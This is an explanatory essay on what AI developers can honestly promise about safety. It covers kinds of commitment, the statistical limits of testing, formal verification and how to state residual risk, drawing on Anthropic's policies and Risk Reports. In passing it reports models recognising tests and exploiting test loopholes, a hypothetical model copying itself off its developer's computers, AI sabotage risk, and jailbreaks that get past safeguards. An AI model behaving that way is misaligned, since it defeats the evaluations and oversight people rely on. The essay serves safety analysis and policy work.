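# Making commitments about AI safety that cannot be guaranteed

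## Guarantees, assurances, commitments and goals

Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) publish policies on how they will keep their systems from causing serious harm. These policies contain several kinds of statement, only some of which bind the company. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets out an industry-wide standard of protection for AI models that could help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, writes that it expects "to continuously meet the criteria" but adds that "we cannot make guarantees about an evolving landscape with continually adaptive attackers".

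A customer or legislator who reads that sentence learns what the company expects and what it will not vouch for. The sentence does not promise that nobody will ever build a weapon with Claude's help. No developer or regulator can honestly promise that, so they need to work out what they can say instead that others can hold them to.

Anthropic is one of the *frontier developers*, the companies that build the most capable general AI models. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses "frontier" for general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of today's most advanced ones, so the category changes as models improve. *Safeguards* are the measures a developer takes to keep a model from doing harm or from helping someone else do it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that whether people can misuse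 an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on those safeguards and on how developers test them. For weapons, Anthropic lists classifiers (separate programs that screen what passes between user and model), access controls for trusted users whom it exempts from the classifiers, and security against theft of the model. It also lists red-teaming, in which testers attack the system to find weak points, and rewards for outsiders who report ways around the safeguards.

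*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after a developer has applied all its safeguards. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide by two international standards bodies for people who draft product standards, starts from the premise that every product carries some. It defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and ranks three ways to reduce it, with designing out the hazard first, adding guards second and informing users third. Design comes first because even good guards fail or people get past them, and users ignore instructions. Most of the measures on Anthropic's list are guards, and some of the people trying to get past them will study each failed attempt and try again.

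In the passage around the quoted sentence, Anthropic commits to maintaining or strengthening its present protections. It also says it expects to keep meeting the industry standard, but it does not commit to this and declines to guarantee it. The standard is less strict than it may first appear. It requires a developer to make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its models. Anthropic is therefore declining to guarantee that it will always have such an argument, and it never offered to guarantee that no catastrophe will happen.

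### Six kinds of statement

Philosophers of language distinguish an utterance's content from its force, which is what the speaker does by saying it (Searle and Vanderveken, *Foundations of Illocutionary Logic*, 1985). "You will leave the room" and "Leave the room!" have the same content, but the first is a prediction and the second is an order. Similarly, "The model will resist attack" can be the content of a forecast, a guarantee or a goal, and the force determines what counts as failure.

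| Kind of statement | What the speaker does | What makes it false or broken |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | States that an outcome will or will not happen, and accepts responsibility if that proves false | False if the outcome goes the other way; broken if the speaker then refuses to make good |
| Assurance | Tries to make the hearer confident enough to rely on something, with or without evidence | False if the thing is not as the speaker described it; misleading, even if true, when the speaker had no grounds |
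| Forecast | States what the speaker expects to happen, on some evidence | Wrong if the event does not happen; a stated probability needs many cases to test it |
| Disclosure of risk | Tells the hearer what harm could still happen, and how likely or severe the speaker thinks it is | False if the speaker misstates the risk or leaves out something known that would change the picture |
| Commitment | Binds the speaker to do something, and gives others grounds for complaint otherwise | Broken if the speaker does not do it |
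| Public goal | Publishes a target that the speaker intends to reach and report on, without promising to reach it | Missed if the speaker falls short; broken if the speaker never tries or never reports |

A guarantee has two parts. On Searle and Vanderveken's analysis the speaker asserts some state of affairs P and also promises a compensation Q, such as exchange or repair, in case P turns out not to hold. Roughly:

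guarantee(P) = assert(P) and, if not P, promise(Q)

A maker of washing machines can guarantee every machine, while knowing that a few will break down, because the guarantee promises a remedy and the maker has budgeted for repairs. This arrangement works less well when no remedy could make up for the loss. An AI company could refund a customer whose bank account an attacker emptied through its product, but it could not compensate the victims of an epidemic in any comparable way. In that case, a "guarantee" would be only an assertion.

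Refusing to guarantee something is also a speech act. Searle and Vanderveken distinguish making no promise by staying silent from openly saying "I do not promise". Anthropic's reservation is explicit, which makes it harder for anyone to complain later that the company had implied a guarantee. However, the reservation is not a prediction of failure.

In Searle and Vanderveken's sense, to assure is to assert something in order to convince a hearer who has doubts. The definition doesn't require evidence, so a spokesman who tells a worried parent that a chatbot is fine has given an assurance even if nobody has tested it.

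Engineers use the word in almost the opposite sense. In ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), a standard on vocabulary, assurance means "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved", so reassuring words alone don't count. From here on, "assurance" has its everyday sense, and *safety case* means an engineering argument, structured and backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues, and carmakers and healthcare organisations have since adopted them. Critics speak of "paper safety" when a safety case merely rubber-stamps a conclusion, which makes it an assurance in the everyday sense. One way to guard against this is to include the doubts. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) recommends telling whoever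 decides on a model's release how much confidence the argument deserves and where the main remaining uncertainty lies.

Forecasts also need evidence, but they fail differently. If a company puts the chance of a serious breach this year at 5 percent and a breach happens, the forecast may still have been a good one. But if the company had made twenty such forecasts and six breaches had followed, it would need to explain why breaches were so much more frequent than it predicted.

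When someone discloses a risk and the harm then occurs, the harm doesn't show whether they were truthful. In its *Risk Report* for August 2026, Anthropic argues that the expected harm from known misalignment, where a model pursues ends its makers did not intend, is low. It lists as one limitation that the models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believes. If they do, the estimate was wrong, but the disclosure of the doubt was accurate. A disclosure becomes more like a warning when the speaker also wants the hearer to do something about the danger.

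A commitment concerns the speaker's own conduct, so a company can honestly make one about a system it does not fully understand. But others have grounds to complain about a breach only if they can tell that it happened. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores AI companies on eight commitments that the US government had obtained from them. In one, the companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", and it is hard to say what would break that commitment. Wang, Huang and colleagues found no criteria in the text for deciding whether a company had complied, so they had to divide the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators before they could score anyone. They recommend that a commitment state its specific goal and the evidence that would show completion.

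Some of the commitments in Anthropic's current policy come closer to this, although the policy binds the company to less than its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) did. The company has committed to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and to show the unredacted version to at least 200 employees. Outsiders can check when the reports are published, but only insiders can check how many employees see the unredacted version.

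Many commitments in AI are conditional. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes "if-then commitments" as a key part of developers' safety frameworks, with a specific response following when a model reaches a capability that the developer has defined in advance. Searle and Vanderveken distinguish a speech act with conditional content from a speech act that takes place only if a condition is met. "We commit to adding safeguard S if a model reaches capability C" binds the company today, while "If a model reaches capability C, we will make a commitment about safeguard S" leaves it free on safeguards until then. A company that withdraws its statement a week before its model reaches C breaks a commitment about S only if it used the first wording.

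The condition can also be ambiguous. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research, and the company can treat it as met based on what it observes *or expects*. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it had met this threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had published its judgment, which it called uncertain, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a model and the other is about where the research is heading. But anyone checking a commitment that depends on the threshold has to know whether the commitment refers to a model or to the direction of the research.

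A public goal carries a small commitment. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets targets that the company calls "public goals against which we will openly grade our progress", as opposed to hard commitments. Anthropic can miss a target without breaking its word, but it has committed to reporting the misses and to trying not to lower targets simply because it cannot reach them.

### What "safe" means

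ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Tolerable risk is the level that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values. The guide treats "acceptable risk" as the same thing, though who has the authority to accept it is a separate question. A product can be safe by this definition and still hurt people. For example, some people will fall from ladders that count as safe.

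ISO/IEC note that the public often takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, which they call a misunderstanding because the word should mean protected from recognized hazards that are likely to cause harm. They advise against using "safe" and "safety" as descriptive adjectives when they add no useful information, because readers are likely to take them as an assurance that there is no risk. They recommend naming the objective instead, as in "protective helmet" rather than "safety helmet" and "slip resistant floor-covering" rather than "safe floor-covering". ISO/IEC (1990) had already warned that readers would take the word "safe" as "an assurance of guaranteed freedom from risks of harm".

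The guide still uses the adjective in "inherently safe design", which means removing a hazard or reducing a risk through the design itself. The phrase "recognized hazards" is a bigger difficulty, at least for AI. People have long known how heads get injured, but AI developers are still finding out what their models can do. One limit that Anthropic's August Risk Report lists for its own analysis is that capabilities can change suddenly as models grow. A model could be safe from every recognized hazard and still carry a large risk.

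### Trying the definitions on four sentences

The statement "Our model is safe" is an assurance. Under the ISO/IEC/IEEE standard, a proper claim can specify a property, the limits within which it must stay, the period and conditions for which it holds, and how uncertain all this is. The statement includes none of these details. A speaker who follows Guide 51 means that the residual risk is tolerable, but many listeners will understand that there is no risk. After an accident, those listeners will think the statement was false, and the speaker can insist that it was true. Guide 51's advice to say "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet" would help here, because a narrower claim such as "the model refuses requests for nerve-agent recipes" is one that a tester can disprove if it is false.

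A company that says "We will not release a model that fails test T" is making a commitment. It breaks that commitment only by releasing a model that fails T, whether or not anyone is harmed. It could keep its word and still release a model that does great damage in a way T does not measure. Before relying on the commitment, a careful reader would ask who runs the test, whether the company may change it or repeat it until the model passes, and whether "release" covers use by the company's own staff.

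"We aim to halve successful attacks by June" is a public goal if a company publishes it and reports the result. If successful attacks fell by only 30 percent, the company would miss the target without breaking the terms of the goal. It would break them if it reported nothing in June, or if it switched to an easier test in April without telling anyone. The number of successful attacks can also rise because more people attack, so the company would do better to name the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed in a defined test.

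The sentence "Our new filter will stop these attacks" can be a forecast or a guarantee. An engineer may mean that the filter did well in trials, while a customer may hear that the company will take responsibility for any attack that gets through. If one does, the engineer's forecast was wrong, but the customer wants compensation. Adding "we think it very likely that" would make the sentence clearly a forecast, and adding "or we will cover your losses" would make it clearly a guarantee.

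In a February 2026 goal that now appears in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic wrote "We will establish" an internal method for finding jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its safeguards. The method was supposed to match or beat the combined efforts of all the outsiders in the company's reward program. "We will" sounds like a commitment, but the target date of January 1, 2027 and the place on the Roadmap make it a public goal. Anthropic also gave a forecast, stating "moderate confidence" that it could succeed. It reported that it had reached the goal on October 6, almost three months early, so the ambiguity never had to be resolved.

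## Whether AI safety could be guaranteed

The argument that nobody can guarantee the safety of an advanced AI system has five premises:

1. People can give a general-purpose model more different inputs than anyone could try.
2. Testers can run only a finite number of tests, so some failures may escape them.
3. Attackers adapt to the defences they meet.
4. A model may recognise a test and behave differently outside it.
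5. Some hazards will be ones that nobody foresaw.

If these premises are true, testing can help developers lower the risk but can never show that it is zero. Each premise faces an objection, and some of the objections lead to mathematical proof, a different kind of evidence that can cover every input at once.

### The premises and their objections

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5,000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, too many to test. Most of them are gibberish or near-copies of one another, but a small change of wording can turn a model's refusal into an answer, so a tester who has tried two similar prompts can't be sure about a third. Neural networks are less predictable between test points than car bodies are. Carmakers don't crash a car at every possible speed, because a car that protects its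 passengers at 50 and 60 kilometres an hour will probably protect them at 55.

The objection to the premise about finite tests is that a developer can run a very large number of them, using thousands of copies of a model at once. Whether that is enough depends on how rare a failure has to be. In 2025, it was not enough for some of the gravest risks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that several companies released models that year with additional safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

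Some defences hold even when attackers adapt. Cryptographers can prove that a protocol resists every attacker with limited computing power, including those who study it for years, as long as certain mathematical problems are hard. They can do this because they can define a break-in exactly, for example as reading a message without the key. Nobody has an equally exact definition of "helping someone build a weapon". AI developers can adapt too, by banning accounts and retraining their classifiers, but they cannot promise to stay ahead of attackers.

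Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to tell tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests, and they warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. Testers can make tests harder to recognise, for instance by replaying requests from real users, because a model that cannot tell the difference will behave the same way in both settings. This works best for everyday behaviour. It is much harder to convincingly stage the rare situations that developers have the most reason to worry about, such as one in which a model could copy itself out of its developer's computers.

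Engineers can remove some unforeseen hazards by limiting what a system can do. A program with no network connection, for example, cannot send anything to anyone. However, companies sell general-purpose models for whatever uses their customers think of. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that established practice begins by stating a system's intended use, and that most AI risk standards predate frontier models and cover narrow systems. It also finds little stable scientific consensus, because the technology changes so fast.

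### What a clean test record shows

Suppose that a model has passed every one of n tests. The record does not show that the model never fails, but it does put a limit on how often it is likely to fail. Let p be the probability of failure in each trial, and assume that p stays the same and that the trials are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next. The probability of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that remains plausible after a clean record, set this probability to 5 percent:

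(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

When n trials produce no failures, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, n trials without a failure would have had less than a 5 percent chance. This does not mean the true rate has a 95 percent chance of being lower, because that probability also depends on how likely different rates were before the test.

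With 3,000 trials and no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1 percent. A service with that record that handles a million such requests a day could still fail 1,000 times a day. To show a rate below one in a billion, testers would need about 3 billion trials without a failure. At one trial a second this would take 95 years, although 10,000 copies of a model working in parallel could finish in three and a half days. If a single trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7 divided by the number of trials, and testers need over 50 percent more trials to show the same rate.

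In 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center made a similar calculation for aircraft in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. The usual requirement for software on which lives depended was a failure probability of around one in a billion for a flight of up to ten hours. For a ten-hour flight, this means an average of 10 billion hours between failures. Engineers would wait about 1.14 million years to see the first failure if they tested one unit, or 114 years if they tested 10,000 at once.

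Flight software is especially hard to test because it has to respond about ten times a second. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system received only one input a day and testers could run each input in a tenth of a second, testing would take 1.32 years. A chatbot is closer to that system, so the number of trials is less of an obstacle for AI than it was for aircraft. But Butler and Finelli add that somebody also has to determine whether each output was correct. For a language model, this means grading billions of answers, probably with another model. If that grader wrongly flagged one harmless answer in a thousand, people would have 3 million false alarms to review. If it always missed a certain kind of harmful answer, longer testing would not reveal the problem.

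Butler and Finelli argue that two shortcuts also fail. One is to find bugs, fix them and extrapolate the improvement. They took data from an experiment in which a program's failure rate per input fell from 98 percent after the first fix to under 0.1 percent after the sixth. On that trend, the programmers would have had to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft standard, and the last would have taken 340,000 years to appear. The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version is wrong once in a million inputs and the errors are independent, two will be wrong together about three times in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. An AI developer who multiplies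 the miss rate of a model's own refusals by that of a separate classifier also assumes independent errors, but a cleverly disguised request may well get past both.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. They considered someone who has no strong prior belief about a system's failure rate and has watched it run for t hours without failing. For this person, the chance that it runs for another s hours without failing is t/(t + s), so a billion hours without failure would justify only even odds of another billion. They also looked at other evidence, such as good engineering practice and models of how a system's parts combine. Adding this to the test results justified a higher level of reliability, but not the level that the most critical systems require. Barrett, Bloomfield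 and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, still describe a "massive increase in rigour and evidence" between everyday reliability and the reliability of aviation.

Aircraft software at least operates in conditions that engineers can describe in advance. The rule of three depends on such stability because it applies only when the tests are drawn at random from the same inputs that the system will meet in use. Testers can break this assumption themselves, for example by generating 3,000 prompts from 30 templates. Prompts from the same template may succeed or fail together, so the tests could provide little more evidence than 30 independent trials, with an upper bound on the failure rate of 10 percent instead of 0.1 percent.

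A failure rate measured on ordinary requests does not predict how often an adaptive attacker will succeed. If a model gives a harmful answer to one ordinary request in a million, that figure can be correct and still not apply to an attacker. He chooses each request based on the responses to earlier ones, so his trials are neither random nor independent. When he finds a prompt that works, he can reuse it and post it online, and the success rate for people who copy it may be close to 100 percent.

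Changes in use have a similar effect, even when nobody intends harm. A company may connect its model to email, or a hospital may start using it for drug doses, and the model can then fail at a different rate than it did in the tests. Butler and Finelli note that if the rate changes over time, testers have to estimate it separately for each moment of interest, which takes even more testing. The rule of three is still useful for accidental failures in a stable use, such as sorting the same kind of invoice every day.

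Per-request failure rates can also make AI look more dangerous than it is. Most failures do no serious harm, few users want to cause any, and someone who gets a dangerous answer still has to act on it. A developer could account for this when estimating risk, but these are estimates about people that testing the model will not confirm.

### What undecidability rules out

Some people think that Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, settles whether AI safety could be guaranteed. The theorem applies to any property that some programs have and others lack, provided the property concerns what a program does and not how its code is written. For any such property, no algorithm can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether the program has it.

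No algorithm can always tell whether a program will ever print the recipe for a nerve agent. Suppose that a checker could. For any program P, someone could write a new program that runs P silently and then prints the recipe. The new program would print the recipe if and only if P eventually finishes, so the checker could be used to tell whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

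The theorem rules out a checker that works for all programs, but some individual programs can still be proved safe. For example, it is easy to prove that a program that prints "hello" and stops is harmless. Practical verification tools work within this limit by sometimes returning "don't know". A cautious engineer can refuse to run any program that gets this result, though this means rejecting some safe programs. Engineers can also write a program from the start with the proof in mind.

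Rice's theorem does not apply to a language model whose prompts and answers are limited in length, because the model always finishes and has a finite number of possible inputs, which could in principle all be checked. But nobody can work through 10^5,000 prompts one by one, so a proof would have to deal with huge numbers of them together. It would also need a precise definition of harmful answers that covers hints, translations and recipes split over several conversations.

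### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that developers should aim for proofs about AI systems all the same. Their framework has three parts:

- a *world model*, which is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the world around it
- a *safety specification*, which is a mathematical description of the effects that people find acceptable
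- a *verifier*, which provides a proof that others can check, showing that the system meets the specification as long as the world model is right

For an AI system that runs a regional power grid, the world model would include the physics of the lines and generators and the range of demand the grid might face. The specification would require the current in every line to stay below a limit. The verifier would have to show that nothing the system does can push a line over its limit, or that the probability of this in any year is below some figure. Nobody would need to understand the system's neural network, because engineers could check each action it proposes and allow only those that come with a valid proof.

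Such a proof would answer much of the argument against guarantees. It would cover every input the world model allows, including ones an attacker has yet to invent. An AI model could not pass by recognising a test, because the proof does not rely on a sample of its behaviour. The proof could still miss hazards the designers did not foresee. If they forgot that control messages can arrive late, the lines could overheat even though the proof was valid.

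Critics of the framework focus on this gap between the mathematics and the world. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that guarantees will at most cover rough approximations of the physical world over short periods. A power grid is also a favourable example, since engineers already have good equations for it. For a model that answers questions about biology, the world model would have to cover what a stranger does with an answer, and the specification would have to distinguish dangerous explanations from textbook material.

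Defenders of the approach can reply that a world model does not have to be accurate if it is pessimistic enough. The designers of the grid controller could assume that messages may arrive up to a minute late, and a simple backup could take over whenever the grid does something the model does not allow for. This makes the guarantee more believable, but it also makes useful actions harder to prove safe, and if few actions can be proved safe, the controller will do very little. The approach therefore looks most promising for AI systems with a narrow job in surroundings that engineers understand well. It is much less useful, at least for now, for the general assistants that frontier developers sell.

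### The proofs for 123 software libraries

The amount of work required used to be another objection. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) notes that *formal verification*, which means proving mathematically that a program has some stated property, has historically taken years of expert effort. On October 22, 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source software libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

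The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for *fuzzing*, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether any make it crash. Anthropic took existing fuzz tests, with 239 entry points into the libraries, and turned the outcome each test looks for into a mathematical statement that the program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes. This means it must not crash, misuse memory (by reading past the end of a stored list, for example) or fail an assertion, a check that programmers have written into the code. The proof covers all of these inputs, while a fuzzer tries only a sample. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits.

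Claude wrote the proofs, and the core of the proof checker Rocq checked them, so nobody has to trust Claude. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it does not matter if a language model invents nonsense when it writes a proof, because the checker rejects every invalid proof and the model has to try again. The proofs come to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), an article on a Russian software news site. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

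The proofs cover some things and leave out others:

| | Covered | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 239 entry points in 123 libraries, compiled for RISC-V processors, in some cases after Claude had patched bugs | Parts of the libraries that these tests never run, older unpatched versions, and versions for other processors |
| Failures | Crashes, memory errors and failed assertions | Wrong results that no assertion catches |
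| Inputs | Everything under 64 megabytes | Larger inputs |
| Surroundings | A mathematical model of the processor and of Linux, with one thread of execution and a fixed amount of memory | Programs that do several things at once, faulty hardware, and any way in which the real system differs from the model |

EconoTimes notes that the work does not establish that the libraries have no other bugs. The choice of processor also matters. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, writes that x86 processors are much more widely used than RISC-V processors and harder to model. The announcement, which came eight days after Anthropic's, presented a machine-checked proof for a complete x86 program running on Linux.

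Every proof of this kind also rests on a part that the checker takes as given. Google DeepMind's *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) proves properties of the encryption code behind the messaging app Signal, including that an attacker who steals today's keys cannot read yesterday's messages. AI agents generated about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and descriptions of how the processor works. A mistake in those 26,000 lines could leave a valid proof of the wrong statement. In another project, which verified a virtual machine called SP1, the Ethereum Foundation lists what a reader has to take on trust, including the proof checker, the translation of the official processor specification, and the consistency of the machine's memory.

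Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that specification and modelling become the bottleneck as proofs get easier to produce. Their company sells verification services, so they have an interest in saying that this work still needs experts, but the SP1 and Signal projects support their conclusion. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about formal verification but gains little confidence from hearing that a system has been "formally verified", because people use the term to mean very different things.

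The 239 statements are about ordinary software, where "does not crash" has an exact meaning, and not about the behaviour of Claude or any other AI model. They can still make AI somewhat safer, because the safeguards around a model, such as protection against theft, run on ordinary software with ordinary bugs. They also show that a developer can make an absolute claim about a complicated existing program if the claim is narrow enough. Even then, the proof supplies only the assertion in a guarantee, and somebody would still have to accept responsibility if the real processor differed from the proof's model of it.

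### Two meanings of "unavoidable"

The limits of testing and proof support the claim that residual risk is unavoidable in one sense: anyone who deploys a frontier model will leave some risk in place, whatever safeguards they add. The claim can also mean that the public has no choice but to live with the risk. That does not follow from those limits, because they don't show that anyone has to deploy such a model.

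Ziosi and colleagues describe risk management as eliminating a risk or reducing it to an acceptable level. ISO 31000, the general international standard for risk management, lists deciding not to start an activity as one way to treat its risk. A developer can eliminate the residual risk of a planned model by not building it, or reduce the risk by waiting, offering the model to fewer users or leaving out a capability.

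Developers often answer that if they hold back, a competitor will build the same thing. If that is true, one company's restraint will not reduce the risk to the public much. But this prediction about competitors needs its own evidence, and it does not address what companies and governments could do together. Holding back also has drawbacks. Without Claude, attackers might still be able to find the memory error in libexpat. Barrett and colleagues treat both deploying and not deploying as decisions that people can justify only if they understand the system and the case for its safety well enough.

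A developer also loses this choice once it publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, because nobody can recall all the copies. The remaining risk is then unavoidable, though it was avoidable before publication. A company that says "some risk is unavoidable" leaves out its choice to release the model. It could instead say, "If we release this model, some risk will remain, and we have decided to release it", so that listeners would know whom to ask for the reasons.

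## Stating the risk that remains

A company that releases a model despite some remaining risk has to tell people what that risk is. If it says only that the risk is "low", customers don't learn what might go wrong, who might be harmed, or what could change the company's mind.

A complete statement of residual risk has seven parts: the harm, the people exposed to it, the period, a probability or range, the safeguards the estimate assumes, the quality of the evidence, and what would change the estimate. Suppose a company sells a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs on customers' computers, and has told its customers only that "the risk of losing data is low". The right-hand column below expands this into a complete statement, with numbers invented for illustration.

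| Part | What the company could write |
|---|---|
| Harm | The agent permanently deletes data of which the customer has no other copy. |
| People exposed | The 200,000 businesses that let the agent change their files, and the people whose records those businesses keep. |
| Period | January 1 to June 30, 2027. |
| Probability | We expect about 12 businesses to lose data, and the number could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 40. For an average business, the chance is about 1 in 17,000, with a range from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 5,000. |
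| Safeguards assumed | The agent asks for permission before deleting anything, and the customer has not switched this off. |
| Evidence | We know of six such losses in 30 million sessions over the past six months. We rely on customers to report them, so we may have missed some. We have no record yet for the version that we will release in March. |
| What would change the estimate | We will revise it if customers report more than five losses in a month, or if the March version deletes files without permission in our tests. |

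A company that had six losses in 30 million sessions and expects 60 million sessions in the next six months should expect about 12 losses. But six losses are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The company could plausibly have seen six if the true average were anywhere between about 2 and 13 losses per 30 million sessions, which gives a range of 4 to 26 for the next six months. The company then raised the upper end to 40 because it is about to release a new version. It chose 40 by judgement, without a formula.

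The row on people exposed also matters for consent, because the people whose records a business keeps usually have no say in whether it uses the agent.

### The event, the evidence and the comparison

*Communicating Uncertainty About Facts, Numbers and Science* (van der Bles et al., 2019) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. *Direct* uncertainty is about a fact or number itself, and people can often express it as a range. *Indirect* uncertainty is about the quality of the evidence for that fact or number. The paper mainly covers claims that are already true or false, such as those about the current unemployment rate, but the distinction is just as useful for forecasts.

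For example, two engineers might each estimate that a component has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. One has seen a thousand failures in a million trials, and the other is guessing. Another hundred trials would hardly affect the first estimate but could change the second tenfold. A buyer who hears only "1 in 1,000" can't tell whether to wait for more tests.

A risk statement also needs to specify whether it covers the *absolute risk*, the whole risk a system poses, or the *marginal risk*, what the system adds to the risk from other available systems. If the coding agent's customers would otherwise use a rival product that would lose the data of 10 businesses, the agent's absolute risk is 12 losses and its marginal risk is 2. Both figures are correct, but a company that wants to look safe will prefer to report the marginal risk.

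Marginal risk and total risk can differ much more when many companies sell similar products. Suppose ten companies offer models that could help the same terrorist. If any one of them withdrew its model, the terrorist could use another, so the marginal risk of each model is close to zero. All ten companies could truthfully report this even if the total risk were large.

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic commits to assessing both kinds of risk, though it defines "absolute" differently, as the risk there would be across the industry if every AI developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. This prevents a company from using its competitors' risks to excuse its own, but it doesn't measure the harm Claude might actually do.

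### Words, percentages and reference classes

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, defines its probability words numerically. "Very likely" means a probability of more than 90 percent, and "very unlikely" means less than 10 percent. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested whether readers understand the words this way. They gave 223 people 13 sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probabilities the sentences conveyed.

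Readers took the IPCC's terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, reading "very likely" as too low and "very unlikely" as too high. They also disagreed with one another, partly according to their views on climate change. The IPCC's published table of definitions was not enough to fix this. Readers did better when the sentence itself included the numbers, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". Budescu and other colleagues found the same pattern in 2014 with samples from 24 countries.

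These results suggest that many people who read that a catastrophe is "very unlikely" will imagine a higher probability than the writer meant. The IPCC's definitions would not suit catastrophes anyway. A 9 percent chance of a dry summer is small, but few people would call a 9 percent chance of a global epidemic a "very low" risk. People interpret such words differently depending on how bad the outcome is, and the size of that difference varies from person to person.

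Readers can also misunderstand a risk stated as a number. In *"A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow"*, Gigerenzer and colleagues (2005) asked pedestrians in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what that forecast means. Meteorologists mean that when the weather is like today's, it rains the next day in 3 out of 10 cases. A majority chose this answer only in New York. In the four European cities it was the least popular answer. People there most often thought it would rain 30 percent of the time, and next most often that it would rain in 30 percent of the area.

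The pedestrians could not tell from the forecast what the 30 percent referred to. The set of cases that a probability refers to is its *reference class*, and Gigerenzer and colleagues recommend that forecasters always state it. "A 1 percent risk of catastrophe" is at least as ambiguous, because it could mean 1 percent per year, per model or over the whole future of AI. If a company releases five models a year and each independently carries a 1 percent risk, the risk for the year is almost 5 percent.

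### The ratings in Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's ratings began with a trial run in October 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would take misaligned actions that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that Anthropic used the rating to mean that the models posed no "significant risk" of actions that would "contribute significantly" to such an outcome, but "significant" is also vague.

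In February 2026, Anthropic rated four risks:

- sabotage by AI models inside powerful organisations: "very low but not negligible"
- AI that automates research and development in key fields: "very low"
- known kinds of chemical and biological weapons: "very low but not negligible"
- novel chemical and biological weapons: "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty"

The reports contain most parts of a complete statement. For each risk, Anthropic describes the harm, the models it considered, the safeguards and the evidence. It also explains what would change its mind about sabotage. It would consider serious harm very unlikely if models could not reliably carry out complex technical tasks and people closely reviewed their work, but "highly plausible" if models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with little oversight.

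The February ratings don't include probabilities, though, and only the one for novel weapons comes with any statement about indirect uncertainty. The sabotage rating also leaves unclear which risk it describes. Anthropic is mainly concerned with sabotage that makes some other catastrophe much more likely, for instance by raising its probability by half. Suppose, for illustration, that this catastrophe has a 1 percent chance of happening without sabotage, and that sabotage has a 1 in 1,000 chance of raising this to 1.5 percent. Sabotage then adds only 1 in 200,000 to the chance of catastrophe. "Very low" could describe either the 1 in 1,000 or the 1 in 200,000.

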